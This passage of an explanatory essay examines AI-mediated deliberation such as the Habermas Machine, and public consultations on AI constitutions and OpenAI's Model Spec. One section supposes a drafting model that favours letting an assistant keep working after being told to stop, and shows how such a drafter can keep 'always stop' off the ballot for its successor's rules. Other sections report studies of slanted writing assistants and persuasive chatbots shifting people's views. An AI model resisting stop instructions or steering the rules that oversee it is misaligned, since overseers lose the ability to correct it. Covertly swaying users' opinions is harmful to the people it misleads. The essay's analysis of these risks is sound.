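| Discussion | Small groups with a facilitator | None; members write, rate and criticise in private |
| Who writes the text | Members and staff in an assembly; a poll has no joint text | The drafter, with members' critiques |
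| Final measure | A vote or a second survey | Both: rankings of the drafts and a second rating of each proposal |
| Anonymity among members | No | Yes |
| Time for each question | A weekend or several | About 15 minutes |

The briefing and experts are the easiest missing features to restore, since the machine's design allows an organiser to send members a booklet first. Tessler and colleagues (2026) go further and imagine an AI "expert on tap" that answers questions from documents the organisers have vetted, or a coach that helps people put their views into words before the group begins. They also warn that such an assistant could steer people towards a conclusion while informing them. An assembly's members can at least hear two experts contradict each other, whereas people who rely on an assistant's summary of both see only as much of the dispute as the summary includes.

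Discussion is harder to restore because some of the machine's advantages come from removing it. Members can be frank, no confident speaker takes up half the time, and adding a participant doesn't shorten anyone else's turn. But Dee can't ask Amir how he would answer Colin's worry that 16-year-olds copy their parents.

Adding a drafter matters most for deliberative polls, where facilitators manage the conversation and don't write proposals. Tessler and colleagues point out that a poll with a Habermas Machine would be something new, because it could produce policy statements that weren't on the questionnaire. In an assembly, a facilitator could start from the machine's drafts and edit them before showing them to anyone.

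Enríquez and colleagues think AI should make it easier to get information, translate, and sort thousands of comments, but shouldn't shorten the thinking itself. They argue that people need time to understand others' views and change their own, and that a process that cuts this time loses the change of mind that makes deliberation valuable. They would therefore see the 15 minutes per question as a drawback, while Tessler and colleagues list speed among the machine's main benefits.

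### AI in recent polls and assemblies

Organisers of real events have mostly used AI to facilitate discussion. Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls uses an automated moderator to manage small video discussions. Tessler and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study in which participants rated discussions with this moderator as highly as those with human moderators, for instance on whether the group had considered opposing arguments. In 2025, Fishkin and co-authors argued that automated moderation can increase the quantity and quality of deliberation. Participants on the platform still talk to one another, unlike those using the Habermas Machine.

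Two 2025 initiatives apply the approach to AI itself. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with large technology companies on a forum that used the platform to gather citizens' views on AI agents. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, the lab and the French consultancy Missions Publiques launched a coalition that aims to have more than 10,000 people worldwide deliberate about how to govern AI. That would be very large by the standards of these events, and would include about one person in 800,000.

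*Habermolt* goes much further in the other direction, since it drops the random sample as well as the discussion.

None of this shows whether a machine-mediated assembly does as well as an ordinary one. The 2024 study compared human and machine mediators on who wrote the better statement, and both worked from paragraphs that participants had written privately. In a fairer test, researchers would recruit one random sample, give everyone the same briefing, and assign half to facilitated tables and half to the machine. They would then compare what people knew, how their views had changed, and whether they still accepted the result some months later.

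### Agreement as the goal

Volpe believes that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about building a consensus generator. He is concerned about the nature of the agreement it produces, its moral inclusiveness, and the idea of rationality built into it. He thinks these issues bear on people's practical autonomy, their capacity to decide for themselves how to act.

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues in more detail against consensus as a goal. The machine's designers named it after Habermas for the idea that ideal deliberation ends in agreement, which Palomo Hernández considers a misunderstanding of Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions on one another. That doesn't mean a good discussion must end in agreement, and in a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable".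 A democracy can settle a disagreement by majority vote or compromise, and the losing side may reopen it. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine has no comparable way to end, because ending a round by declaring the parties' positions irreconcilable would count as a failure.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention neither critic, but part of their paper works as a reply. A group statement may record what the members disagree on, so it could serve as the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. They also quote with approval the idea of "economization on disagreements", or narrowing a dispute to the points on which people really differ. A statement that records disagreements can win the ranking, so Palomo Hernández is wrong if he means that the design excludes such statements.

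His objection still applies to the ballot. Members can rate every draft badly, but they must rank the drafts and finally choose between two of them, so they cannot vote to leave the matter open. An organiser could easily fix this by adding "no joint statement" to the list. Under the Schulze method, that option would win whenever a majority preferred it to each draft.

### Private and divided participation

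Palomo Hernández counts only four times that a member acts, twice to write and twice to evaluate, always alone. He compares this to factory owners who divide a complex job into small tasks so they can measure each one and make it cheaper. The members supply material, and the model relates one person's reasons to another's. Members never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He concludes that they are "political patients", people to whom politics happens, rather than agents.

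Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology, objects on similar grounds in his post for the computing magazine CACM. He denies that isolated exchanges with a machine count as deliberation. He thinks disagreement and emotional reactions, though uncomfortable, show people which values lie beneath an opposing view, so a system that removes them removes the most useful part of deliberation.

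Members' exchanges with the machine would not count as deliberation. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what a user writes but do not reflect on their own norms and change course as a result.

Tessler and colleagues concede that private mediation loses trust, empathy and reciprocity, but argue that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Former enemies who have to live together may need to trust each other more than they need a well-worded text, whereas a committee drafting a policy may mostly need the text. Tessler and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether a proposal lasts without personal trust among the people who made it.

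The experiments support the critics less than one might expect on one point, since groups converged after working on a joint statement but not after merely reading one another's opinions. But this is evidence only about the result, because a person who moves towards the group after reading a fluent paragraph has not had to answer anyone's arguments or had anyone answer hers.

### Who sets the questions and who owns the machine

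Palomo Hernández also objects to how the experiments chose their topics. Democratic theorists such as Robert Dahl hold that the members of an association should control its agenda, but the designers filtered out questions likely to provoke extremist or offensive views without publishing a definition of either. He notes that their hand-written examples include whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and suggests they could have included the regulation of large technology companies instead. Another example is whether to "further" increase corporate taxes, which may suggest to readers that these taxes have already risen a lot.

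He admits that this is more a fault of the experiments than of the machine, since a group could give it any question. Real assemblies are open to the same complaint. In Ireland, for example, parliament rather than the assembly's 99 members put abortion on the agenda.

The political-economy critique concerns power outside the session. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Oleart and Palomo Hernández's argument that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems takes the politics out of them and cuts out the organisations that stand between citizens and the state. Tenants who want lower rents can form a union, threaten to withhold rent and bargain. If a consultation collects each tenant's paragraph separately, their numbers can shift the average response, but they cannot act together. On this view, a larger and cheaper assembly could leave them weaker.

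Palomo Hernández thinks ownership makes this worse, because Google developed the Habermas Machine. He suggests that publishing research on a socially useful application makes AI more attractive to the public and may weaken demands to regulate it. He offers no evidence that this was the researchers' motive, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He says citizens shouldn't have to rely on the good faith of a company with an interest in the outcome.

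Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask in their closing discussion who should train and deploy such a system, but don't answer. A public body could run one itself and choose the drafter and the voting rule openly. That would address ownership but wouldn't bring back the unions and parties.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes several changes that respond to the other criticisms. Every statement would have to include a line naming the conflicts that remain. The system would trace each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by deleting a contribution, writing the clause again and seeing how much it changed. Members could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and the final text would need human ratification with a right of veto. Each person would get three challenges per round, and people from poorly represented clusters would get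 more, according to the formula

3 + 2(1 − p)

where p is the share of the representation that the person's cluster has. Someone whose cluster has a tenth would get 4.8 challenges, or nearly five. The proposal is a blueprint that nobody has yet tested, and the veto would revive the problem of a single spiteful refusal. It also still has people contesting a text instead of talking to one another, so it answers Sætra only in part.

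### Lafont's objection to the benchmark

The philosopher Cristina Lafont questions whether even an excellent assembly has authority over people outside it. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that the members change their minds because of what they read and hear. Random selection makes them resemble the public at the start, but by the end they no longer do, because the public hasn't been through the same process. If a government adopts their conclusions just because the assembly reached them, it asks everyone else to defer blindly, without having heard the reasons and without any means of holding the members to account.

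Suppose a minister eased the asylum rules because support in the virtual assembly had risen from 39 to 51 per cent. Most of the public would still hold the views the members started with. The minister would have to tell them that they would probably have come to support the change after three hours of online deliberation, which is an appeal to hypothetical agreement. An opponent could reply, as Dworkin's poker player could have, that he never agreed, and could fairly ask for the reasons that persuaded the members who changed their minds.

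People defer to juries and parliaments they are not part of, but juries mostly apply laws that others have made, and voters can remove a parliament. Ireland's assembly avoided the problem because its recommendations had no force until a parliamentary committee had examined them and the whole electorate had voted. In Texas, most customers had no part in the weekends, but the legislators who imposed the renewable target answered to voters. In both cases the decision drew its authority from a process in which everyone could take part, and the assembly or poll informed that process. If an AI system's statements matched the quality of an assembly's, that would justify using them only as advice.

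Tessler and colleagues suggest that digital tools could let more people take part, narrowing the gap between those who deliberate and those who live with the result. If everybody took part, nobody would have to defer to others, but deliberation itself would change. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, quoted by Palomo Hernández, favours using AI to widen deliberation and accepts that this means giving up "the ideal of all minds engaged in one common deliberation". Each person would work on a statement with a few others and receive the rest of the country's views as text.

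Lafont would keep assemblies, but she thinks they should prompt public debate, for example by showing where considered opinion departs from current opinion. An organiser using the asylum result this way would publish the shift together with the arguments that caused it. The Habermas Machine's records contain the members' paragraphs and critiques but not which of these changed anyone's mind, so the organiser would also have to ask everyone whose view shifted what had persuaded them.

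## Using collective statements to set AI values

Ireland's assembly advised a parliament and an electorate, but a company that consults the public about an AI model decides for itself what to do with the advice, and then has to turn it into the model's behaviour. The company chooses whom to ask, collects their views, drafts principles, selects some of them, trains a model and tests the result, and some of what people wanted is lost at each step.

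### A public constitution for Claude

OpenAI began with small commitments. In June 2023, a sample of 1,000 Americans matched to the US population submitted and ranked statements about what they wanted ensured to make AI safe. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI promised to consider the results and respond to them, but not to adopt them. OpenAI also gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop tools for public input, The Decoder reported.

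*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, went further and trained a chatbot on a constitution made up of the public's principles. During training, a model compares pairs of possible answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle in the constitution. The developers then train the chatbot towards the chosen answers.

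The participants were 1,002 US adults. A survey company matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so if that is a fair guide, the filter may have excluded about two adults in five.

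Participants voted on short statements on a version of Polis, and had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's own constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. The process could use opinions only about how a chatbot should answer, not about what the company should build. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because changing a chatbot's constitution doesn't give it any way to report a crime.

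To select principles, the researchers used Polis's bridging score, which multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups. Polis found two groups, with roughly two-thirds and one-third of the participants. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted the two documents to be of similar length so that training would work equally well on both. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85 per cent agreement in both groups, or with full agreement in one and 72 per cent in the other, so a principle could enter the constitution even if more than a quarter of one group had not agreed with it. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the researchers would have included statements with lower scores.

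*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is too harsh a description of the selection rule, since a statement that everyone in the smaller group rejected would score zero even if two-thirds of all participants supported it. But the rule protects only the minorities that the software detects. It does not protect people who dissent in small numbers in both groups, however serious their objection.

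The researchers merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea would not gain weight because several people had submitted it. They also rewrote each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A principle that nearly everyone supported now counted no more than one that barely passed. The participants had voted on individual statements, not on the finished list.

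About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version emphasised objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often encouraged good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters scored them almost equally. The largest gap in the raters' scores, 22 points, means they would choose one model about 53 per cent of the time. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, whereas the other model refused to answer.

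The model's answers to opinion polls also matched those of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less closely. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who want an impartial assistant may not want one that shares their politics, so a poll of political opinions is a poor test of whether the model does what they asked for.

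Huang and colleagues showed that the constitution changed the model in a plausible direction, but they did not directly measure how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

Little of the public constitution reached the products people use. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

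### Collective dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked Americans for guidelines on how an AI assistant should handle narrower subjects, namely medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants wrote and judged opinions on a platform that looks for points on which different groups agree. GPT-4 turned those points into policy clauses, which experts and members of the public revised before a final vote. The process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 participants. Support for the finished guidelines was between 75 and 81 per cent overall and at least 70 per cent in each demographic group the researchers examined, including supporters of each political party.

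Unlike Anthropic's participants, these people voted on the finished text. But someone can vote for a whole policy while opposing one of its clauses. The researchers also didn't apply the policy to a model, so the figures don't show how a model would behave under it.

The later paper *Chain of Alignment* (2024) instead has the public set the objectives and experts write the rules meant to achieve them. This suits a subject like mental health, where most people know what they want for someone in distress but not which reply would help. It also gives the experts a good deal of power, because they could justify either of two incompatible rules as serving the same objective.

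### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and said it wanted much broader public input. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported results from about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write their reasons in their own language.

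Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then gave a reasoning model the Spec and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

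The 80 per cent agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it appears. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, guessing would produce 50 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might agree with people's rankings whatever the Spec said. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement is due to the Spec.

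OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A model looked for patterns and tested new wordings automatically, and a researcher read the rankings and reasons and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed a point about hints of suicidal intent that the automated method missed, but reading every response would not work with many more participants. Internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt.

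OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one of the adopted changes. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people. It now allows political content written for a broad audience, even about a specific politician or party. The summary also lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt despite public support. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because it risked large-scale political targeting, and deferred the second until it had better safeguards.

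In this round, public input clarified a rule, but OpenAI kept its own position on two subjects where many people wanted something different. That is not necessarily wrong, because the participants only compared possible answers to one request at a time. Nobody asked them to consider millions of tailored messages before an election. People who would receive those messages might have a reasonable objection that a ranking exercise would never reveal. But OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give that objection, and it did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

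### Writing down the reasons

The same study collected criteria as well as rankings, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published in *CoVal* for other researchers to use. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests.

Only the participant who added a criterion saw and rated it. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 has a weight of 8, while one that sixteen people rated 5 on average has a weight of 10. This is a strange way to measure what a crowd wants, because one enthusiast counts for almost as much as sixteen people with a milder preference, but it keeps unusual views in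 the record.

The researchers also made a condensed version with at most four criteria per request, chosen for high ratings and compatibility with one another. For a request asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full list includes one criterion that the model should give both sides and another that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. The condensed version keeps only the first. Hitzig and colleagues say the condensed version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among their participants.

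To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer just over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs, and the condensed set of criteria did as well as the full one. Dropping the conflicting criteria seems not to have made the scores less accurate, but a test against the crowd's average ranking would hardly show whether they had become less accurate for a minority.

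### Who writes the documents

Company staff still write these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change, that dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and that a group from many departments approves the final version. Public criticism, feedback forms and exercises such as the 2025 survey have led to many changes, but OpenAI does not estimate how much of the text resulted from them. In another 2026 post, on training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI wrote that deciding which values AI systems should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input".

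In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, replacing a list of principles with a long essay on the model's character and priorities. Its staff wrote the text and took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Expert comments can improve a document, but they don't establish that the public accepts it.

OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach real agreement when they wrote down the trade-offs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete. They want the Spec to sharpen disagreements instead of hiding them behind pleasant wording. A consensus system that learns to draft only from endorsement would not be trained to do this.

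### Which public?

All these exercises assume that a small representative sample can stand for the whole population, which Revel and Pénigaud call the microcosm hypothesis. The assumption works well for a single country, where a random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the population is one million or a hundred million. But it works only once someone has specified which population the sample should represent.

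An AI company could count the views of its users, everyone in the countries where it operates, or everyone in the world. It might, for example, survey people in two countries about a rule that its assistant should never criticise religious figures.

| | Country X | Country Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 100 million | 400 million |
| Users | 60 million | 40 million |
| Support for the rule | 70% | 40% |

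The rule has the support of 58 per cent of users and 46 per cent of the population, and the result is a tie if each country has one vote. A larger sample wouldn't remove these differences. Users have a claim to be counted because they read the answers, but people who never open the app may still read articles it helped to write or apply for jobs it helps to fill. Counting only users gives richer countries with better internet access more influence over rules that affect everyone.

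A worldwide sample of 1,000 also gives little information about any single country. OpenAI's survey had an average of about 37 participants per country outside the United States, which would give a margin of error of 16 points even if they were a random sample. A margin of five points in each of 190 countries would require about 73,000 people. At the rate Konya and colleagues paid per participant, that would cost roughly half a million dollars. Translation and recruitment in poor or closed countries would add to the cost, but a large AI company could afford it. However, some governments would not allow an honest survey, and no sample would determine how to combine the countries' answers.

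### From a group of five to a population

A Habermas Machine session provides a different kind of evidence, because five people endorse a text written for them. If 55 per cent of a population would endorse a statement, a random group of five would endorse it unanimously about one time in twenty. If a company ran 200 such groups, about ten would be unanimous, and a company that looked only at those ten would think it had found a consensus.

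The statement also suits its own group better than it would suit other people. In the 2022 experiments, members whose opinions the drafter had not read agreed less with the result, though only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Support might therefore fall somewhat in a new sample. A company can check this cheaply by asking several hundred new people to rate the statement, much as Fish and colleagues asked a second group of 100 to rate their slates.

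The new people might rate the statement low because they have reasons that none of the five thought of, or because they missed the discussion that persuaded the five. The company could give half of the new sample the critiques and opinions to read before rating the text. If that half rated it much higher, support for the statement would depend on arguments the public had not heard, and the company would have to make those arguments publicly.

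### When agreed principles conflict

Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to choose between principles when they conflict. They say such choices need much more human input. OpenAI's participants similarly judged erotica without considering children's safety.

High agreement on each principle doesn't guarantee agreement on those choices. Suppose that 90 per cent of a population endorse "respect people's privacy" and 90 per cent endorse "help to prevent serious accidents". At least 80 per cent must then endorse both. Now suppose a man tells the assistant that manages his email that his nearly blind father still drives, and asks it to keep this secret. The people who endorsed both principles might be evenly divided on whether the assistant should warn the father's doctor, and the company couldn't tell from either vote what to train.

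Anthropic asked participants about principles, while OpenAI asked about particular answers. Principles cover many situations but can hide conflicts like this one, which show up in specific cases. Somebody then has to infer a rule from those cases, and OpenAI says that deciding whether reactions to single conversations support a general rule "is not an exact science". A consultation could use both methods by having people endorse principles first and then decide cases where the principles clash. More detailed principles would settle more of these cases. *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles were enough to produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

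### One document, several, or the user's choice

A single shared document is easiest for outsiders to check. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the scattered choices of paid raters. A shared document also protects third parties, because nobody can switch to a version that helps stalkers. But it disadvantages people whose reasonable preferences are not adopted, and OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone.

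OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. This would be a slate of permitted variants instead of a single text. One variant might always present both sides of a political question without taking a position, while another might give its own assessment when the evidence was strong. The difficulty is deciding which users get which variant. If a company assigned variants by country, a government could press for one that suited it, and its critics would have to use that version. If users picked from the list, each would get a variant they had chosen, within limits that others had agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead vary the standards by an AI system's role, so that a tutoring system might follow norms agreed on by teachers, parents and pupils. This makes agreement easier because each document covers fewer questions, but a general-purpose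 assistant may switch between the roles of tutor, secretary and confidant within an hour.

Letting users choose an assistant's settings replaces hypothetical agreement with actual agreement. If a user chooses blunt answers, nobody has to guess whether she would have accepted them. But she can't agree on behalf of the people she writes about or the people who receive messages the assistant writes for her. Many users may also never change the settings, so they would still get the company's defaults.

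The Model Spec already combines these approaches. No user or developer can override its hard rules, which mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law. People can change the defaults that rank below these rules, so the model can make fun of a user who asks for it despite the general policy against abuse. This division makes sense because it lets people make choices that mainly affect themselves while restricting those that could hurt others.

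Public input has the least effect on the hard rules, however. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a proposed change to a rule the higher that rule ranks in its hierarchy. It has a reason for this, since its staff know about risks that survey participants have not considered. But users cannot opt out of these rules, so a user's own choice cannot justify them, and the company has to rely on reasons that everyone could accept.

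A company could use tailored political messages as a test case. It would brief a random sample of people, show them the evidence on targeting that worried its reviewers, and let people who run small campaigns explain why they want the tool, then ask the sample whether to allow such messages. If the participants still wanted to allow the messages and the company still refused, it would publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind.

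## Circularity when an AI drafts the agreement

When a company trains its next model on a text that its present model drafted, the present model has helped to set the standard for its successor. Suppose a company wants a rule for what an assistant should do if a user tells it to stop and the assistant's own reasoning suggests that stopping would be a mistake. A model's values, in this context, are simply its tendencies: the texts it writes often, the ones it rarely writes and the ones it scores highly. The present model leans towards letting the assistant use its own judgement. The process might then run like this:

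1. Amir, Beth, Colin, Dee and Ewan write their opinions.
2. The model drafts sixteen rules. Most of them say that the assistant should normally stop but may finish a task if stopping would cause harm. None says that it should always stop.
3. A second model predicts how the five would rank the drafts, and all but a few drop out.
4. The five rank the remaining drafts and criticise the winner, which the first model rewrites.
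5. The company trains a new model on the final text.
6. At the next consultation, the new model writes the drafts.

Dee would have voted for "always stop", but it was not on the ballot. She can ask for it in her critique, and the drafter will then word her request.

People who call this circular may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Applied to the stopping rule | What would settle it |
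| --- | --- | --- |
| Presupposition | The rule can't justify the model's tendencies, because they helped to produce it. | A description of the procedure is enough. |
| Bias | The rule gives the assistant more freedom than the five would have given it with another drafter. | Similar groups would have to work with different drafters. |
| Drift | Each new model drafts a looser rule than the one before. | Several rounds would have to follow one another, with each model trained on the last result. |

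Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A perfectly balanced drafter would still be open to the charge of presupposition, because somebody had to judge that it was balanced. And a biased drafter need not cause drift if people partly reverse the bias in each text.

### When errors grow

Let b be the distance, in points on some scale, between a model's tendencies and what people would choose after hearing every side well argued. A share s of that distance survives the votes and critiques, and each round adds a new error c, for instance when the company turns the text into training examples. The next model's distance is then

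b(next) = s × b + c

With a starting distance of 10 and a new error of 2 in each round, the result depends on s.

| Share surviving | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 11.9 | 12.71 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 13 | 16.3 | 19.93 | Grows without limit |

So a circle can shrink an error, hold it at some level or magnify it, and pointing out the circle doesn't tell us which.

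This toy model assumes that people's views stay fixed. Suppose instead that the final text is always halfway between the model's position and the public's, that the next model adopts that text, and that the public moves a tenth of the way towards it. The gap of 10 points falls to 4.5 after one round and soon disappears. The public's movement accounts for about 0.9 of those 10 points. Everyone would endorse the last text, and a survey taken then could not detect that the public had moved.

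No published experiment seems to have run a full chain of this kind with real people, but there have been shorter loops. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned the Habermas Machine's drafter on statements that participants in 578 earlier groups had rated highly, so the machine learned partly from earlier drafts. Because people selected those statements, there is some reason to expect s to be below 1. Anthropic created another short loop when it consulted earlier Claude models about its 2026 constitution.

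### Where the drafter's tendencies enter

The proportional veto core makes the drafter's influence easy to calculate, because its definition weights each text by how often the drafter writes it. Suppose the drafter writes only two rules, "always stop" 30 per cent of the time and "stop unless that would cause harm" 70 per cent of the time. In the population, 55 per cent prefer "always stop" and 45 per cent prefer the rule with the exception. With ε set at 0.05, the 45 per cent can block a text if they all prefer other texts that make up more than 60 per cent of the drafter's output. The rule with the exception makes up 70 per cent, so they can block "always stop". The majority would need more than 50 per cent to block the rule with the exception, but "always stop" makes up only 30 per cent. The core therefore contains only the rule with the exception, even though most people prefer "always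 stop". If the drafter's frequencies were reversed, the core would contain only "always stop".

Chooi and colleagues show that giving every text the same weight, a possible way out of the circularity, can fail. In their example, 100 people choose a number between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine want only 0 and one wants only 1. If every number in the interval counts equally, the two numbers that anybody wants have no weight. The paper also considers weighting each text by how much people value it, which would tie the weights to the public. But somebody would first have to estimate those values for texts that nobody has read, and in practice a model would do it.

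The questions are chosen even earlier. For the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues wrote 175 sample questions and used Chinchilla to extend them to 10,000, of which the team kept about 5,500 after review. The drafter and the predictor were also versions of Chinchilla, so one family of models generated the questions, drafted the options and predicted the vote. Participants' ratings guided the choice of questions for the virtual assembly, but people could rate only questions already in the pool. For the stopping rule, asking "When may an assistant finish a task after being told to stop?" would lead to different drafts than asking "Should an assistant ever do so?"

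The predictor is also limited by what earlier drafters wrote, because it learned from people's rankings of their statements. If those drafters never offered a flat rule, no ranking shows how people react to flat rules, and the predictor must guess from other cases. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a system could keep a range of possible preferences for each person instead of a single best guess, and ask the person a clarifying question when it is very uncertain. That would improve the forecast of Dee's vote on the sixteen drafts, but it would not add the draft she wanted.

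Finally, someone has to write the drafting instructions. Chooi and colleagues told a language model to write a statement that would "represent a reasonable middle ground". For abortion, they gave it 20 of the candidate statements and measured how far its text fell short of common ground, with 0 the best score. It scored 0.0095 when the simulated voters were progressives and 0.2313 when they were conservatives. When the model was given only the topic, it also did much worse for conservatives on the environment (0.0843 against 0.0035), but slightly better for them on healthcare and the electoral college, so the lean depends on the subject. A language model also simulated the voters, so some of the gap may come from caricatured conservatives rather than from the drafts.

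### The Habermas Machine's test for slanted drafts

Tessler and colleagues looked for bias in the virtual assembly's data. For each question, they drew a line in the embedding space from a sentence rejecting the proposal to one supporting it, and found where each opinion and group statement fell along that line. A group's bias score was the share of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of its members' median opinion. If biased statements influenced people, groups with higher scores should have shifted further towards agreeing.

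They did, but only by an amount that chance could easily explain. The slope was 0.11 (standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). A similar test in the main experiments, on whether statements that favoured the majority drew people towards the majority, gave a slope of 0.058 (p = 0.37).

This is a weak null result. The 95 per cent range for the first slope runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. If both quantities are shares, as the description suggests, a slope of 0.25 would mean that a group whose statements all leaned towards "agree" shifted 25 percentage points more than a group whose statements never did. A study of this size would reliably detect only a slope of about 0.2 or more. The measure of slant is also noisy, which pulls the slope towards zero. An opinion's position on the line had a correlation of 0.64 with the writer's own rating of the proposal.

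The test also compares groups with one another. It could not have detected a slant of the same direction and size in every group's statements, because the scores would not have varied. It measures only movement between "no" and "yes", and a draft that adds or drops a consideration may not move along that line. The team found that 96 per cent of the group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions, which makes wildly partisan drafts unlikely. In a divided group, though, that range is wide enough to allow considerable slant.

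The summary of the 2024 study states that the shifts in opinion "were not attributable to biases in the AI", but the test shows only that the team did not find a large effect from one kind of bias.

### Drafters that were made to lean

In a stronger design, researchers set the drafter's slant themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) did this with 1,506 people, who wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue that it is, and others used one set up to argue the opposite. Writing with these assistants affected users' views.

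*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the journal version published in March 2026. Participants' views moved towards the AI assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments for the same position, and that warning people before or after the task did not prevent the shift.

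Participants in the Habermas Machine write their opinions before they see any machine text, so no model is involved at the step where these experiments found the larger effect. They then read finished drafts, which is closer to reading ready-made arguments. But the AI writing coach that Tessler and colleagues imagine in their 2026 paper would place a model at that first step. The warnings in these experiments also failed, which suggests that telling participants an algorithm wrote the drafts, as the Habermas Machine's organisers did, may not protect them.

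A chatbot used to persuade can have a much larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than a neutral chat did. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped to choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

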